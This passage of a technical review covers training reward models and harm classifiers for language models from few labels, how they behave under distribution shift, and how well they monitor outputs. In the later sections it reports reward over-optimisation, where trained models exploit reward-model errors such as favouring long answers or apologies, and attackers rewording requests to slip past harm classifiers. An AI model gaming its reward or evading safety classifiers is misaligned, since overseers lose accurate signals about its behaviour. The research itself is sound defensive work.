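Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, compared implicit reward models with explicit ones, which compute a weighted sum of the language model's activations at the end of the output. They trained both kinds from the same six language models, with 1 to 8 billion parameters, using the same labels and Bradley-Terry loss. The table gives the share of comparisons that each kind ranked correctly, averaged over models and test sets.

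| Training data | Test data | Explicit | Implicit |
|---|---|---|---|
| General chat (UltraFeedback) | Same kind | 75.2% | 64.6% |
| General chat (UltraFeedback) | Paraphrased or translated | 66.5% | 60.2% |
| General chat (UltraFeedback) | Maths and code | 62.1% | 72.0% |
| Maths (RewardMATH) | Same kind | 97.1% | 97.2% |
| Maths (RewardMATH) | Other maths problems | 98.8% | 51.5% |
| Maths (RewardMATH) | Chat and code | 50.5% | 51.7% |

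Implicit rewards did much worse than explicit rewards when the wording changed but the task stayed similar. They did better when a model trained on chat judged maths and code. Razin and colleagues leave this second result for future work to explain.

Razin and colleagues prove that an implicit reward model doesn't have to learn to write good outputs in order to recognise them, which contradicts a popular explanation for the gap. For example, a model can score every correct answer above every incorrect one by a margin of 3β while its chance of writing a correct answer rises by a factor of at most e³, or about 20, so a chance that starts at one in a billion can stay negligible. They also trained a model with 1 billion parameters to recognise Hamiltonian cycles, which are routes through a network that visit every point once and return to the start. The implicit version ranked 99.3% of test pairs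 correctly, compared with 98.0% for the explicit version, but never wrote a correct cycle.

One proposed explanation is that implicit rewards depend too much on particular tokens. Take a prompt that asks whether the model agrees with a statement, with "Yes" as the chosen output and "No" as the rejected one. The difference between their log-probabilities depends only on the model's raw scores for those two tokens, because the sum that normalises the probabilities cancels. If training leaves the activations fixed, it therefore changes only the output weights for "Yes" and "No", and the model's accuracy on the pair "Sure" and "Never" remains at 50% however long it trains. An explicit reward model computes its reward from the activations after the answer. "Sure" and "Yes" probably produce similar activations there, so what the model learns about one carries over to the other.

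With longer outputs, implicit rewards can do worse than guessing, because making one phrase more likely can make its paraphrases less likely. In a test with four agreeing and four disagreeing replies, explicit and implicit reward models both ranked the original replies perfectly. On paraphrases, the explicit models were still perfect, but the implicit ones were right only about 2% of the time.

The proof for unseen tokens assumes fixed activations and one-token outputs, but in the experiments Razin and colleagues trained all the weights and used ordinary text. To test two other possible causes of the gap, they trained explicit models on the activations at every token and dropped the reference model from the implicit reward, but neither cause accounted for it.

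Both kinds of model are discriminative, so the comparison concerns the form of the reward, not joint training. It still suggests a risk in estimating g₊ and g₋ with language models. With 500 preference comparisons, two copies of a model could easily learn which phrases happened to occur in the chosen outputs instead of what made raters choose them.

### A text-generation loss as a regulariser

A hybrid can keep the explicit reward and add a term for modelling the outputs. Yang, Ding and colleagues (2024), in *Regularizing Hidden States Enables Learning Generalizable Reward Model for LLMs*, kept the language model's original output layer next to the new reward layer, so both read the same activations. They then minimised

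(1 − α) · Bradley-Terry loss + α · text-generation loss,

with α = 0.01 in most experiments. In the version that worked best, the text-generation loss rewards the model for giving chosen outputs a high probability. It fits part of p(x | y), for the label "chosen" only, so the method is a hybrid. Two other versions used DPO-style losses as the extra term. Those are conditional, since they add a second way of predicting the choice.

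The table shows the percentage of comparisons ranked correctly by reward models built on Gemma 2B, a small language model from Google. HHH-Alignment tests helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness, and MT-Bench contains human judgements of chatbot replies. Neither was part of the training data.

| Labels | Test set | Bradley-Terry loss only | With text-generation loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8,000 | Same source as training | 66.1 | 69.0 |
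| 8,000 | HHH-Alignment | 65.1 | 71.9 |
| 8,000 | MT-Bench | 67.7 | 69.8 |
| 40,000 | Same source as training | 68.8 | 71.5 |
| 40,000 | HHH-Alignment | 70.3 | 78.7 |
| 40,000 | MT-Bench | 69.1 | 73.0 |
| 400,000 | Same source as training | 72.1 | 73.2 |
| 400,000 | HHH-Alignment | 73.4 | 79.8 |
| 400,000 | MT-Bench | 71.2 | 73.4 |

On data like the training set, the gain fell from 2.9 points with 8,000 labels to 1.1 with 400,000, as one would expect if the extra loss mostly reduces estimation error. The effect was larger on Mistral 7B. On RewardBench, a collection of comparisons about chat, safety and reasoning, a reward model trained with the extra loss on 40,000 labels scored 78.3. The ordinary reward model scored 68.2 with the same 40,000 labels and 76.3 with 400,000.

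The gain may not come from modelling the outputs. A new reward layer starts with random weights, and training it can distort the useful activations from pretraining. Yang and colleagues saw signs of this with 8,000 labels, where a reward model with frozen activations scored 68.8 on HHH-Alignment and a fully trained one scored 65.1. They also replaced the chosen outputs in the text-generation loss with web pages, papers and books. With 40,000 labels, the resulting model scored 74.5 on HHH-Alignment and 72.9 on MT-Bench. Unrelated text therefore produced half of the gain on one test and nearly all of it on the other. Much of the benefit seems to come from preserving what the model learned in pretraining, which would not require a joint model of outputs and labels.

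The weight α also has to be chosen carefully, since raising it to 0.1 lowered accuracy on the unfamiliar tests. *GRAM* (Wang, Gan and colleagues, 2025) retested the regulariser independently, and it raised the RewardBench score of an 8-billion-parameter Llama model from 74.1 to 77.4 but lowered that of a 3-billion-parameter one from 72.8 to 71.2.

### Learning to write the outputs first

Wang and colleagues' method, GRAM, trains on the two objectives in sequence. In the first stage, the model learns to write both outputs of a pair from the prompt, which requires no preference labels. In the second stage, it reads the prompt and both outputs and learns to answer "A" or "B" for the better one. The first stage fits the probability of the outputs given the prompt, and the second fits the probability of the label given the prompt and outputs. These are the two factors of a joint model that generates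 the label last. But the second stage drops the first objective, so GRAM is a hybrid in which the model of the outputs serves only as a starting point for a conditional reward model.

The main experiment used 400,000 labelled pairs and hid their labels in the first stage. These are the scores for the Llama model with 8 billion parameters:

| Reward model | First stage | Same source as training | RewardBench |
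|---|---|---|---|
| Explicit reward, Bradley-Terry loss | No | 69.3 | 74.1 |
| Answers "A" or "B" | No | 66.8 | 80.0 |
| Answers "A" or "B", with label smoothing | No | 67.9 | 80.7 |
| GRAM | Yes | 70.4 | 85.1 |

Label smoothing treats each label as 90% certain. Wang and colleagues show that this is the same as minimising a Bradley-Terry loss plus a penalty on the gap between the scores for "A" and "B". GRAM scores 4.4 points higher on RewardBench with the first stage than without it. That stage added no new outputs to the training data, so the gain comes from learning to write the outputs that GRAM later judged.

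Wang and colleagues call the "A" or "B" models generative and note that they do worse than the explicit model on familiar data and better on unfamiliar data. This isn't the two-regime pattern, because both kinds of model are discriminative in the older sense and the number of labels is the same.

A smaller experiment used 5,000 labelled comparisons of summaries and 100,000 unlabelled pairs. That is closer to what the developer has, though still ten times as many labels. Accuracy was 56.5% without the first stage. It rose to 67.4% with unlabelled pairs that included no summaries, 71.6% with a general mix and 74.7% with summaries only. Matching the unlabelled pairs to the task helps, but pairs from other tasks alone gave about 11 of the 18 points. The 56.5% baseline is surprisingly low for a model with 5,000 labels, so a better-tuned baseline might shrink the gain.

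### Guessing which outputs raters would choose

Pseudo-labels can turn a pool of single outputs into training data for preferences. Lee, Lim and colleagues (2025), in *Semi-Supervised Preference Optimization with Limited Feedback*, score each output by its average log-probability per token, multiplied by a constant. They then:

1. estimate how the scores of chosen and of rejected outputs are distributed in the labelled pairs;
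2. find the threshold that would misclassify the fewest of them;
3. treat unlabelled outputs above the threshold as chosen and those below it as rejected;
4. train on both kinds of label, moving the weight gradually from the labelled pairs to the pseudo-labels.

Step 1 uses a very small generative model of one number per output, but only to set the threshold. Training is conditional on the outputs and their real or guessed labels.

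Lee and colleagues prove that, with high probability, a threshold separates all chosen outputs from all rejected ones if their scores are far enough apart. For 611 labelled pairs and a 5% chance of failure, their formula requires the average scores of chosen and rejected outputs to differ by about nine standard deviations. The reward models in this section often misrank 20% to 40% of pairs, so their scores overlap heavily and many pseudo-labels will be wrong.

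The main experiments used 611 or 6,113 labelled pairs and 20,786 single answers from a dataset made for ordinary fine-tuning. Lee and colleagues measured how often GPT-4 Turbo preferred the trained model's replies to those of a reference model, after correcting for length. With Mistral 7B and 611 pairs, their method won 26.7% of the time and the best alternative won 18.2%. With 6,113 pairs, the figures were 30.0% and 19.1%. With Llama 3 8B, their method had no clear advantage at 611 pairs (14.8% against 14.9%) but did better at 6,113 (20.7% against 16.7%).

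These are win rates for a language model, so they don't measure whether its implicit reward predicts human choices any better. The pool also consisted of good answers, and treating a good answer as chosen makes similar text more likely. This is close to ordinary fine-tuning and could explain much of the improvement. A developer's pool of raw outputs would contain more bad answers.

A toy experiment did measure accuracy, using raters who "preferred" the shortest word in a list to the longest and a pool of 1,000 unlabelled examples. With 10 labelled pairs the method reached 84.1%, against 76.2% for the best alternative, and with 100 pairs it reached 96.0%, against 84.6%. Oddly, the method still reached 75.7% with 10 pairs when half of the labels were flipped, so that on average they contained no information. The signal must have come from something other than the labels, perhaps the starting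 model's probabilities or the make-up of the pool.

### Scores that are comparable across prompts

A single threshold works only if scores are comparable across prompts, and the Bradley-Terry loss doesn't ensure this. Adding 100 to both scores for one prompt doesn't change the predicted preference. Xu and colleagues give an example in which the chosen and rejected outputs score 101 and 100 for one prompt, and 1 and 0 for another. The scores rank both pairs correctly, but every threshold misclassifies at least one of the four outputs.

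PerSPL adds a penalty on the square of each labelled pair's average score, which pushes the scores in the example towards 0.5 and −0.5 for both prompts. It also handles disagreement between raters by learning a separate reward for each one. For each rater, it fits a rising curve from score to the probability of being chosen, labels the outputs for which that probability is confidently high or low, and retrains. The same output can therefore count as chosen for one rater and rejected for another. Like the previous method, PerSPL is conditional and uses pseudo-labels instead of modelling the outputs.

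The table shows accuracy for raters whose labels were in the training data. HelpSteer2 had 50 simulated raters, with 50 labelled pairs each, and a pool of 50,000 outputs. The simulated raters' tastes differed more in the "stronger" version. Reddit had 20 real raters who compared summaries, with 100 or 150 labelled pairs each, and about 150,000 unlabelled outputs.

| Data | Labels only | Labels and centring | Labels and pool | All three |
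|---|---|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer2 | 70.9% | 70.9% | 66.5% | 71.6% |
| HelpSteer2, stronger differences | 65.4% | 65.5% | 62.5% | 66.0% |
| Reddit, 100 pairs per rater | 69.5% | 69.4% | 63.7% | 70.7% |
| Reddit, 150 pairs per rater | 69.0% | 69.1% | 62.5% | 70.9% |

Using the pool without centring lowered accuracy by 3 to 6.5 points, several times more than the 0.5 to 1.8 points gained by using it with centring. For new raters, who supplied only 10 to 50 labelled pairs, the pool raised accuracy by at most 0.6 points.

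The pool was more useful when labels were noisy and the unlabelled outputs came from the same language models as the labelled ones. In a test with simulated raters and 20% of labels flipped, the pool added 3.2 points when its outputs came from the same models and 0.7 when they all came from other models. A developer who samples the pool from the model under study is in the first situation.

On Chatbot Arena, 19 real users made 25 comparisons each, giving 475 labels, about as many as in the running example. The pool held 3,166 outputs. PerSPL reached 83.0% for these users and the best method without the pool reached 81.3%, but results varied by 2 to 3 points between runs. An existing reward model, unchanged, already scored 80.3%. PerSPL builds on that model's activations, so most of its accuracy came from preferences that other people had labelled earlier.

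### Preference labels from the pretrained model itself

Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, went further and trained reward models with no human preference labels. Their algorithm searches for a set of labels in which a pretrained model can predict each label from the others. It maximises

α · Σ log p(label | its pair, all other labelled pairs) − number of contradictions,

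where a contradiction is, for example, labelling a as better than b and also b as better than a. Without the penalty for contradictions, giving every example the same label can score well. The search starts from a few random labels, usually eight, and adds or changes one at a time. It keeps changes that raise the objective and occasionally accepts one that lowers it, so that it can escape from a poor start. For Claude models, Wen and colleagues used a faster variant that labels many examples at once.

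They used RewardBench to compare the resulting reward models with ones trained on Anthropic's production-quality human labels. For Claude 3.5 Haiku, the reward model trained on 5,000 unlabelled pairs scored 15.2% higher on average than the one trained on 512 human labels. For the stronger Claude 4 Sonnet, the margin was 6%. This comparison is the closest match to the situation of a developer with 500 labels, although the human-label baseline did not use the other pairs. Such a developer would want to know how well human labels and unlabelled pairs work together.

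With more human labels (5,000 on each side), the unsupervised method was still slightly ahead for Haiku, but human labels became better on average for Sonnet. On two hard subsets, chat comparisons and maths problems, most of the reward models scored close to chance, but Sonnet trained on 5,000 human labels reached 66%.

The quality of the human labels also matters. On Alpaca, a public dataset of about 2,000 training comparisons, a Llama model reached 68.0% when trained on its own labels and 65.5% when trained on human labels. Each human training label came from one annotator, while each test label was the majority vote of four.

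None of this is evidence for a joint model, because the objective contains the probability of each label given the pairs but no term for how common any output is. The unlabelled pairs serve only as questions, which the pretrained model answers using what it learned about helpfulness and harm in pretraining. In a further test, Llama models were given labelled examples in the prompt and judged new cases better with the algorithm's labels than with randomly corrupted labels of the same accuracy. Wen and colleagues suspect that the algorithm's labels better fit the model's understanding of the task.

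That understanding may not match the developer's. Wen and colleagues built a set of poem comparisons in which the "better" poem was always the one that mentioned the sun, and told the model only to judge which poem was better. The algorithm did no better than guessing. A pretrained model could likewise fail to infer a rule that a self-harm reply must suit the user's country, so a developer would still need human labels, or at least written guidelines, to convey it.

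## When the outputs change after training

The theorems in the earlier sections assume that the outputs a classifier scores in use come from the same distribution as those it was trained on, but in practice this is often false. A new version of a language model writes differently from the old one. People who want harmful answers reword their requests until the classifier fails to detect the harmful output. And when a developer trains a language model against a reward model, the training favors high-scoring outputs, including some whose scores are too high.

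Statisticians distinguish two simple kinds of change. In *covariate shift*, the mix of outputs p(x) changes, but raters would still give each output the same label, so p(y | x) stays the same. In *label shift*, the share of harmful outputs p(y) changes, but the mix of outputs within each class, harmful or acceptable, stays the same, and so p(x | y) does too.

### A straight line fitted to a bent boundary

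A discriminative classifier estimates only p(y | x), so covariate shift is harmless if its model can represent p(y | x) exactly. If it can't, the best approximation depends on where most of the outputs are, so it can change when they shift.

Sugiyama, Krauledat and Müller (2007), in *Covariate Shift Adaptation by Importance Weighted Cross Validation*, give an example with two features. The true boundary between the classes is vertical in the upper half of the plane and slants at 45 degrees in the lower half. About 98% of the training examples lie in the upper half, so the straight line that fits them best is close to vertical. In use, 84% of examples lie in the lower half, and about 15% of all examples fall between the vertical line and the true boundary. More training labels would only give a more precise estimate of the same wrong line.

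The standard remedy is *importance weighting*, which multiplies each labelled example's loss by

w(x) = p_use(x) / p_train(x).

These weights make outputs that are common in use but rare in training count for more. *Improving predictive inference under covariate shift by weighting the log-likelihood function* (Shimodaira, 2000) shows that these weights are best for a misspecified model when labels are plentiful. Equal weights are best for a correct model. With a moderate number of labels, the best weights lie between the two.

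*Maximum Likelihood Estimation is All You Need for Well-Specified Covariate Shift* (Ge, Tang and colleagues, 2023) strengthened the result for correct models by proving that no method beats the ordinary unweighted fit by more than a constant factor. The fit's excess loss is of order t/m, where t equals the number of parameters if nothing has shifted. If the outputs in use carry ten times as much information about one parameter as the training outputs did, that parameter adds ten to t instead of one. Ge and colleagues expect the correct-model case to become more relevant because large models can represent almost anything. A linear probe fitted to 500 labels is less flexible, so its developer can't assume the model is correct.

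Weighting makes the fit noisier. Suppose role-play outputs make up 2% of the 500 labelled outputs and 50% of the outputs in use. Each of the 10 labelled role-play outputs then gets a weight of 25, and each of the other 490 gets about 0.51. A common measure of the effective number of examples is (Σw)²/Σw², which here is 39. Raising the weights to a power between 0 and 1 reduces the noise. With a power of 0.5, the effective number rises to 320, but role-play outputs carry only 12.5% of the total weight instead of half. Weighting can't help with kinds of output missing from the labelled set, such as those produced by a new attack.

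Choosing the power is difficult because ordinary cross-validation estimates the error on the old distribution, so Sugiyama and colleagues weight the validation errors too. With 500 labelled examples of the bent boundary, the average error in use was 10.8% with weighted cross-validation and 13.2% with ordinary cross-validation. The best possible power gave 9.0%. The results were almost the same when they estimated the weights from 500 unlabelled examples. On 14 sets of brain recordings, where signals change between sessions, the weighted classifier with the power chosen this way did better than the unweighted classifier on five and worse on one.

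Importance weighting lets a discriminative classifier use unlabelled outputs, because the developer can estimate w(x) without safety labels by training a second classifier to tell old outputs from new ones. A misspecified joint model is also sensitive to covariate shift, probably more so than a discriminative model, because its training objective includes p(x).

### When only the share of harmful outputs changes

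Label shift is the case that favours a joint model, which stores p(x | y) and p(y) separately. The developer can replace the old p(y) and keep p(x | y) unchanged.

Suppose the developer drew the 500 training outputs equally from the harmful and harmless classes, but only 1% of outputs are harmful in use. The odds that a given output is harmful are proportional to the ratio of harmful to harmless outputs, which was 1 in training and is 1/99 in use, so the developer divides the odds estimated from the training set by 99.

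| Probability of harm at 50% harmful | Probability of harm at 1% harmful |
|---|---|
| 50% | 1.0% |
| 90% | 8.3% |
| 99% | 50% |
| 99.9% | 91% |

Without the correction, a classifier that flags everything above 50% would raise far too many false alarms. If it catches 80% of harmful outputs and flags 5% of acceptable ones, only 14% of the outputs it flags in use are harmful. The correction doesn't change the order of the outputs, so it makes no difference to AUROC or to a developer who reviews the highest-scoring outputs.

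A conditional model allows the same correction. With logistic regression, the developer subtracts log 99, or 4.60, from the constant. This works only if the model's probabilities were right for the training mix. If the model gives an output a 90% probability of being harmful, but only 80% of such outputs in the training mix were harmful, the corrected probability should be 3.9%, not 8.3%. A joint model also needs accurate probabilities, and naive Bayes often lacks them, so the joint model's advantage here is smaller than it first appears.

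The developer also has to find out that the new share is 1%. With s and f again the shares of harmful and acceptable outputs that get flagged, the classifier flags a share q = sπ + f(1 − π) overall, where π is the harmful share. Therefore

π = (q − f) / (s − f).

Suppose the classifier flags 5.75% of 500,000 unlabelled outputs. If it flags 80% of harmful outputs and 5% of acceptable ones, then 1% of the outputs are harmful. But if the developer measured the 5% rate on 250 acceptable outputs, the uncertainty in that rate alone gives the harmful share a 95% interval from zero to about 4.6%. A larger unlabelled pool would not narrow this interval, because the 5.75% is already precise. If the developer instead labels 200 of the flagged outputs, about 28 should be harmful, which narrows the interval to roughly 0.7% to 1.3%.

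With a joint model, the developer can also estimate π by running EM on the new outputs with p(x | y) fixed, so that π is the only unknown. This uses the whole output instead of a yes/no verdict, but errors in p(x | y) will bias the estimate.

All of this depends on harmful outputs looking the same as they did in training. That is true if the developer changed only how often each class was sampled, but not if the harmful outputs come from a new kind of attack.

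### Shortcuts that stop working

A classifier that has learned a shortcut can fail when the cue no longer goes with the label. The toxicity experiment by Li and colleagues was one of five such tests. The other four used images:

- In Waterbirds, the background usually matches the type of bird.
- In CelebA, the task is to recognise blond hair, and very few of the blond people are men.
- In Camelyon, the tissue slides in the test set come from a hospital that supplied no training data.
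- In FMoW, the satellite images in the test set come from a different period, and the score is for the worst region.

They trained every model from scratch. The table shows accuracy after the shift, or on the group where the classifier did worst.

| Dataset | Standard discriminative | Best discriminative | Generative |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 32.2% | 32.9% | 79.4% |
| CelebA | 50.5% | 68.9% | 69.4% |
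| Camelyon | 78.3% | 78.3% | 90.8% |
| FMoW | 27.5% | 31.8% | 35.8% |
| CivilComments (toxicity) | 53.3% | 58.1% | 61.4% |

The generative classifier did best on all five benchmarks, but its lead over the best discriminative method ranged from 0.5 to 46.5 points. On ordinary test data, though, it beat the standard classifier on three of the image datasets, lost slightly on CelebA and lost more clearly on CivilComments, the only text dataset. The image classifiers also differed in design and size. The generative model had 395 million parameters, and the smallest discriminative one had 26 million. Larger discriminative models did no better on Waterbirds, so size probably doesn't explain the generative model's lead there.

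Li and colleagues attribute the gains to a difference in how the two kinds of model train. Once a discriminative model can classify most examples confidently using the shortcut, its loss on them is close to zero and they no longer change its weights. It then memorises the remaining examples. A generative model has to predict the whole input, so it always has more to learn from each example. On CivilComments, they found that the discriminative model's gradients on the majority of examples quickly vanished, while the generative model's did not. This fits the explanation but doesn't prove it, since the generative model's gradients could come from grammar and topic as easily as from toxicity.

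In their simulations with 32 training examples and 1,024 features, the generative method did better both before and after the shift when the irrelevant features were very noisy, and the discriminative method did better both times when those features had little noise. At intermediate noise levels, the discriminative method did better before the shift and worse after it.

A model that is robust to shortcuts may not be robust to damaged text. Kasa, Gupta and colleagues found that label-first language models tolerated fewer dropped or replaced tokens than an encoder. An attacker can easily add misspellings and junk text, which are probably more like dropped or replaced tokens than like a change of background.

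### A probe on a new model version

Updating a model can break a probe even if the texts stay the same, because the new version may represent them differently. Sahoo, Jain and colleagues (2026) simulated this in *I Can't Believe It's Not Robust*. They trained a logistic regression toxicity classifier on embeddings (a language model's activations for a whole text, scaled to length 1), then added random noise to the embeddings of the test comments. The classifier's AUROC fell from at least 0.85 to about 0.50. Its average confidence fell only from 0.85 to 0.73, and 72% of its mistakes had a confidence above 80%.

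Sahoo and colleagues describe noise of 0.02 as a turn of about one degree. But when the noise is independent, they add that amount to each of about 900 coordinates, so the noise has a total length of about 0.6 and turns the embedding by about 30 degrees. They didn't test a real model update, which would also change the embeddings more systematically. The experiment shows that a broken classifier can remain confident, but it doesn't show that small updates break classifiers.

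One recommendation is to retrain the classifier after every update. Retraining a probe needs no new labels at first, because the labels apply to the texts rather than the activations. The developer can run the same 500 labelled texts through the new model and refit the probe. If the new model also writes differently, the covariate shift remains, and the only direct check is to label some of the new model's outputs.

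### Detectors that learn only from safe outputs

A *one-class detector* models only p(x | acceptable) and flags whatever is improbable under that model. It needs no harmful examples, so in principle it can catch kinds of harm that nobody has labelled yet.

In *Local Sparsity Enables Unsupervised LLM Safety Detection*, Chen, Kur and colleagues (2026) tested such detectors on the activations of six language models, with about 206,000 safe examples for each. The unsafe test data covered hateful language, adversarial attacks and requests for harmful content. Their own methods use a sparse autoencoder, a network that represents the activations as a much longer list of features, only a few of which are active for any one text. One method groups the safe examples into clusters, keeps the features that are active most often, and scores a new output by its distance from the nearest cluster centre.

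| Model | AUROC, best one-class detector | AUROC, supervised probe | Caught at 5% false alarms, best one-class detector | Caught at 5% false alarms, supervised probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ministral 8B | 0.914 | 0.993 | 69% | 96% |
| LLaMA3 8B | 0.937 | 0.972 | 46% | 91% |
| Qwen3 8B | 0.942 | 0.993 | 64% | 96% |
| GPT-oss 20B | 0.925 | 0.990 | 73% | 95% |
| Gemma 4 26B | 0.904 | 0.983 | 64% | 94% |
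| Qwen2 1.5B | 0.794 | 0.982 | 36% | 88% |

On the five larger models, the best detector's AUROC was 0.04 to 0.08 lower than the supervised probe's. The gap was much wider at a threshold a developer might use. With false alarms limited to 5%, the detector caught 22 to 45 percentage points fewer of the harmful outputs. These figures also slightly overstate how well the detectors would do in practice, because the best one differed between models and a developer without harmful labels couldn't tell which to choose. However, the probe was trained with labels for unsafe data, so it may not perform as well on a kind of harm missing from those labels.

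Simple density models did almost as well as the new methods. Averaged over the five larger models, a mixture of Gaussians fitted to ordinary activations had an AUROC of 0.903 and a single Gaussian 0.893, compared with 0.904 and 0.909 for the two main methods with sparse features.

The theory behind the clustering method resembles Ng and Jordan's. The detector estimates separately how often each feature is active, so the number of safe examples needed to pick out the most active ones grows with the logarithm of the number of features. But the constant can be large. With 16,384 features, a 5% chance of failure and a one-percentage-point gap between how often the last feature kept and the first one dropped are active, the formula gives about 1.1 million examples. The theorem also doesn't establish whether harmful outputs lie far from the clusters.

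A developer's unlabelled pool doesn't consist entirely of safe outputs either. If 1% of 500,000 outputs are harmful, a density model fitted to the pool is trained on 5,000 harmful outputs and may classify the most common kinds of harm as normal.

### False alarms on unfamiliar harmless text

Harmless outputs can also be improbable. Chen and colleagues added harmless text from two sources absent from training, one describing everyday situations and the other containing helpful conversations. The AUROC of their clustering method fell to between 0.265 and 0.750. On three of the six models it was below 0.5, meaning that harmful text typically looked more normal than harmless text. Between 12% and 92% of the unfamiliar harmless texts triggered false alarms, depending on the model.

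Harmful texts and unfamiliar harmless texts tended to fall into different clusters, so Chen and colleagues rescaled the scores within each cluster using a small labelled sample. With labels for 1% of each type of text, the AUROC of the two sparse methods rose to between 0.962 and 0.990, and they wrongly flagged at most 4.1% of the unfamiliar harmless texts. A supervised probe scored between 0.953 and 0.981 in the same comparison. But the labelled sample came from the same sources as the test data, so the detector lost its main advantage, and the test doesn't show how it would perform on a third unfamiliar source.

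False alarms matter more when harm is rare. In a pool of 500,000 outputs with 5,000 harmful ones, a 5% false-alarm rate produces 24,750 false alarms. At the Qwen3 8B rates, the detector would catch about 3,200 of the harmful outputs, so a reviewer would read nearly nine flagged outputs for each harmful one. A new product feature or a new group of users could increase false alarms severalfold.

### Training towards the reward model's mistakes

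Training against a reward model shifts the outputs toward those the reward model overrates. Developers usually add a penalty of strength λ on the Kullback-Leibler divergence from the starting model. *How Neural Reward Models Learn Features for Policy Optimization* (2026) describes the ideal result of training with this penalty, in which each output's original probability is multiplied by exp(r(x)/λ), where r(x) is the reward model's score for output x, and then rescaled. If the reward model overrates an output by Δr, the error therefore multiplies that output's odds against a correctly rated one by an extra factor of exp(Δr/λ). *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) uses this relationship to trace rating errors through training.

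Suppose a reward model overrates one kind of output by 0.5, and that kind makes up 0.1% of outputs before training. If all other rewards are equal, training with a penalty of λ = 0.1 multiplies its odds by e⁵ = 148 and raises its share to 13%. Halving λ raises the share to 96%. A test on 500 random outputs from before training would have a 61% chance of including none of this kind.

Researchers call the result *reward over-optimisation*, in which the reward model's score keeps rising while the quality people care about stalls or falls. In *Better Call Reward* (2026), a study of legal reasoning, the score rose from −0.5 to +1.7 during training while the true reward stayed near zero. The answers grew by 87 words on average, and many reached the length limit. *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) describes a reward model that had learned to give high scores to apologies.

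Developers cannot rely on a drop in overall quality to warn them of a problem. With visual rewards for robots, *CriticHack* (2026) found cases in which task success rose while one specific kind of failure became more common. A developer who tracks only average helpfulness could similarly miss an increase in harmful replies.

Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025), in *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, treat over-optimisation as covariate shift in a misspecified model. The reward model is the best fit to the starting model's outputs, and even unlimited labels on those outputs wouldn't make it the best fit to the new ones. They retrain it in stages with importance weights. For a labelled pair (a, b), the weight is

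π_new(a) π_new(b) / [π_old(a) π_old(b)],

where π_old and π_new are the language model's probabilities before and after the training so far. The developer knows both, so this takes no new labels or outputs. In tests on summaries and chatbot replies, it performed significantly better than standard training.

Long outputs can make the weights extreme. If the new model makes every token 1% more probable, the weight of a pair of 500-token outputs is 1.01¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 21,000. Ackermann and colleagues prove an error bound that grows in proportion to the largest weight. With 500 labelled pairs, a few pairs could dominate the fit unless the developer flattens the weights or keeps the new model close to the old one.

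### Whether p(x) helps to flag unfamiliar outputs

A developer who kept the old model can compute the probability it assigns to each new output. The average of log π_new(x) − log π_old(x) over new outputs is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which measures how far the outputs have moved and requires no labels. *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) suggests tracking this divergence, or the disagreement between several reward models, because over-optimisation is hard to detect without labels on the new outputs.

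Raw p(x) is a poor test of whether a single output is unlike the training data. An ordinary 600-token output can have a log-likelihood 100 nats lower than an ordinary 500-token one only because it is longer. Averaging over tokens removes this effect, but a reply that repeats one phrase can then score as very likely. A density model of activations avoids some of these problems, but Chen and colleagues' results show that it can flag new topics as harmful.

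A model of p(x) is therefore more useful for choosing which outputs to send to raters than for deciding which are bad. It will still miss some over-optimisation. Reward models tend to give higher scores to longer and more heavily formatted answers, according to *Forecasting How RLHF Responds to Reward-Model Edits Before Training* (2026). Such answers were also common before training, so a model of p(x) won't necessarily mark them as unusual. The developer should also label a random sample of all the new outputs.
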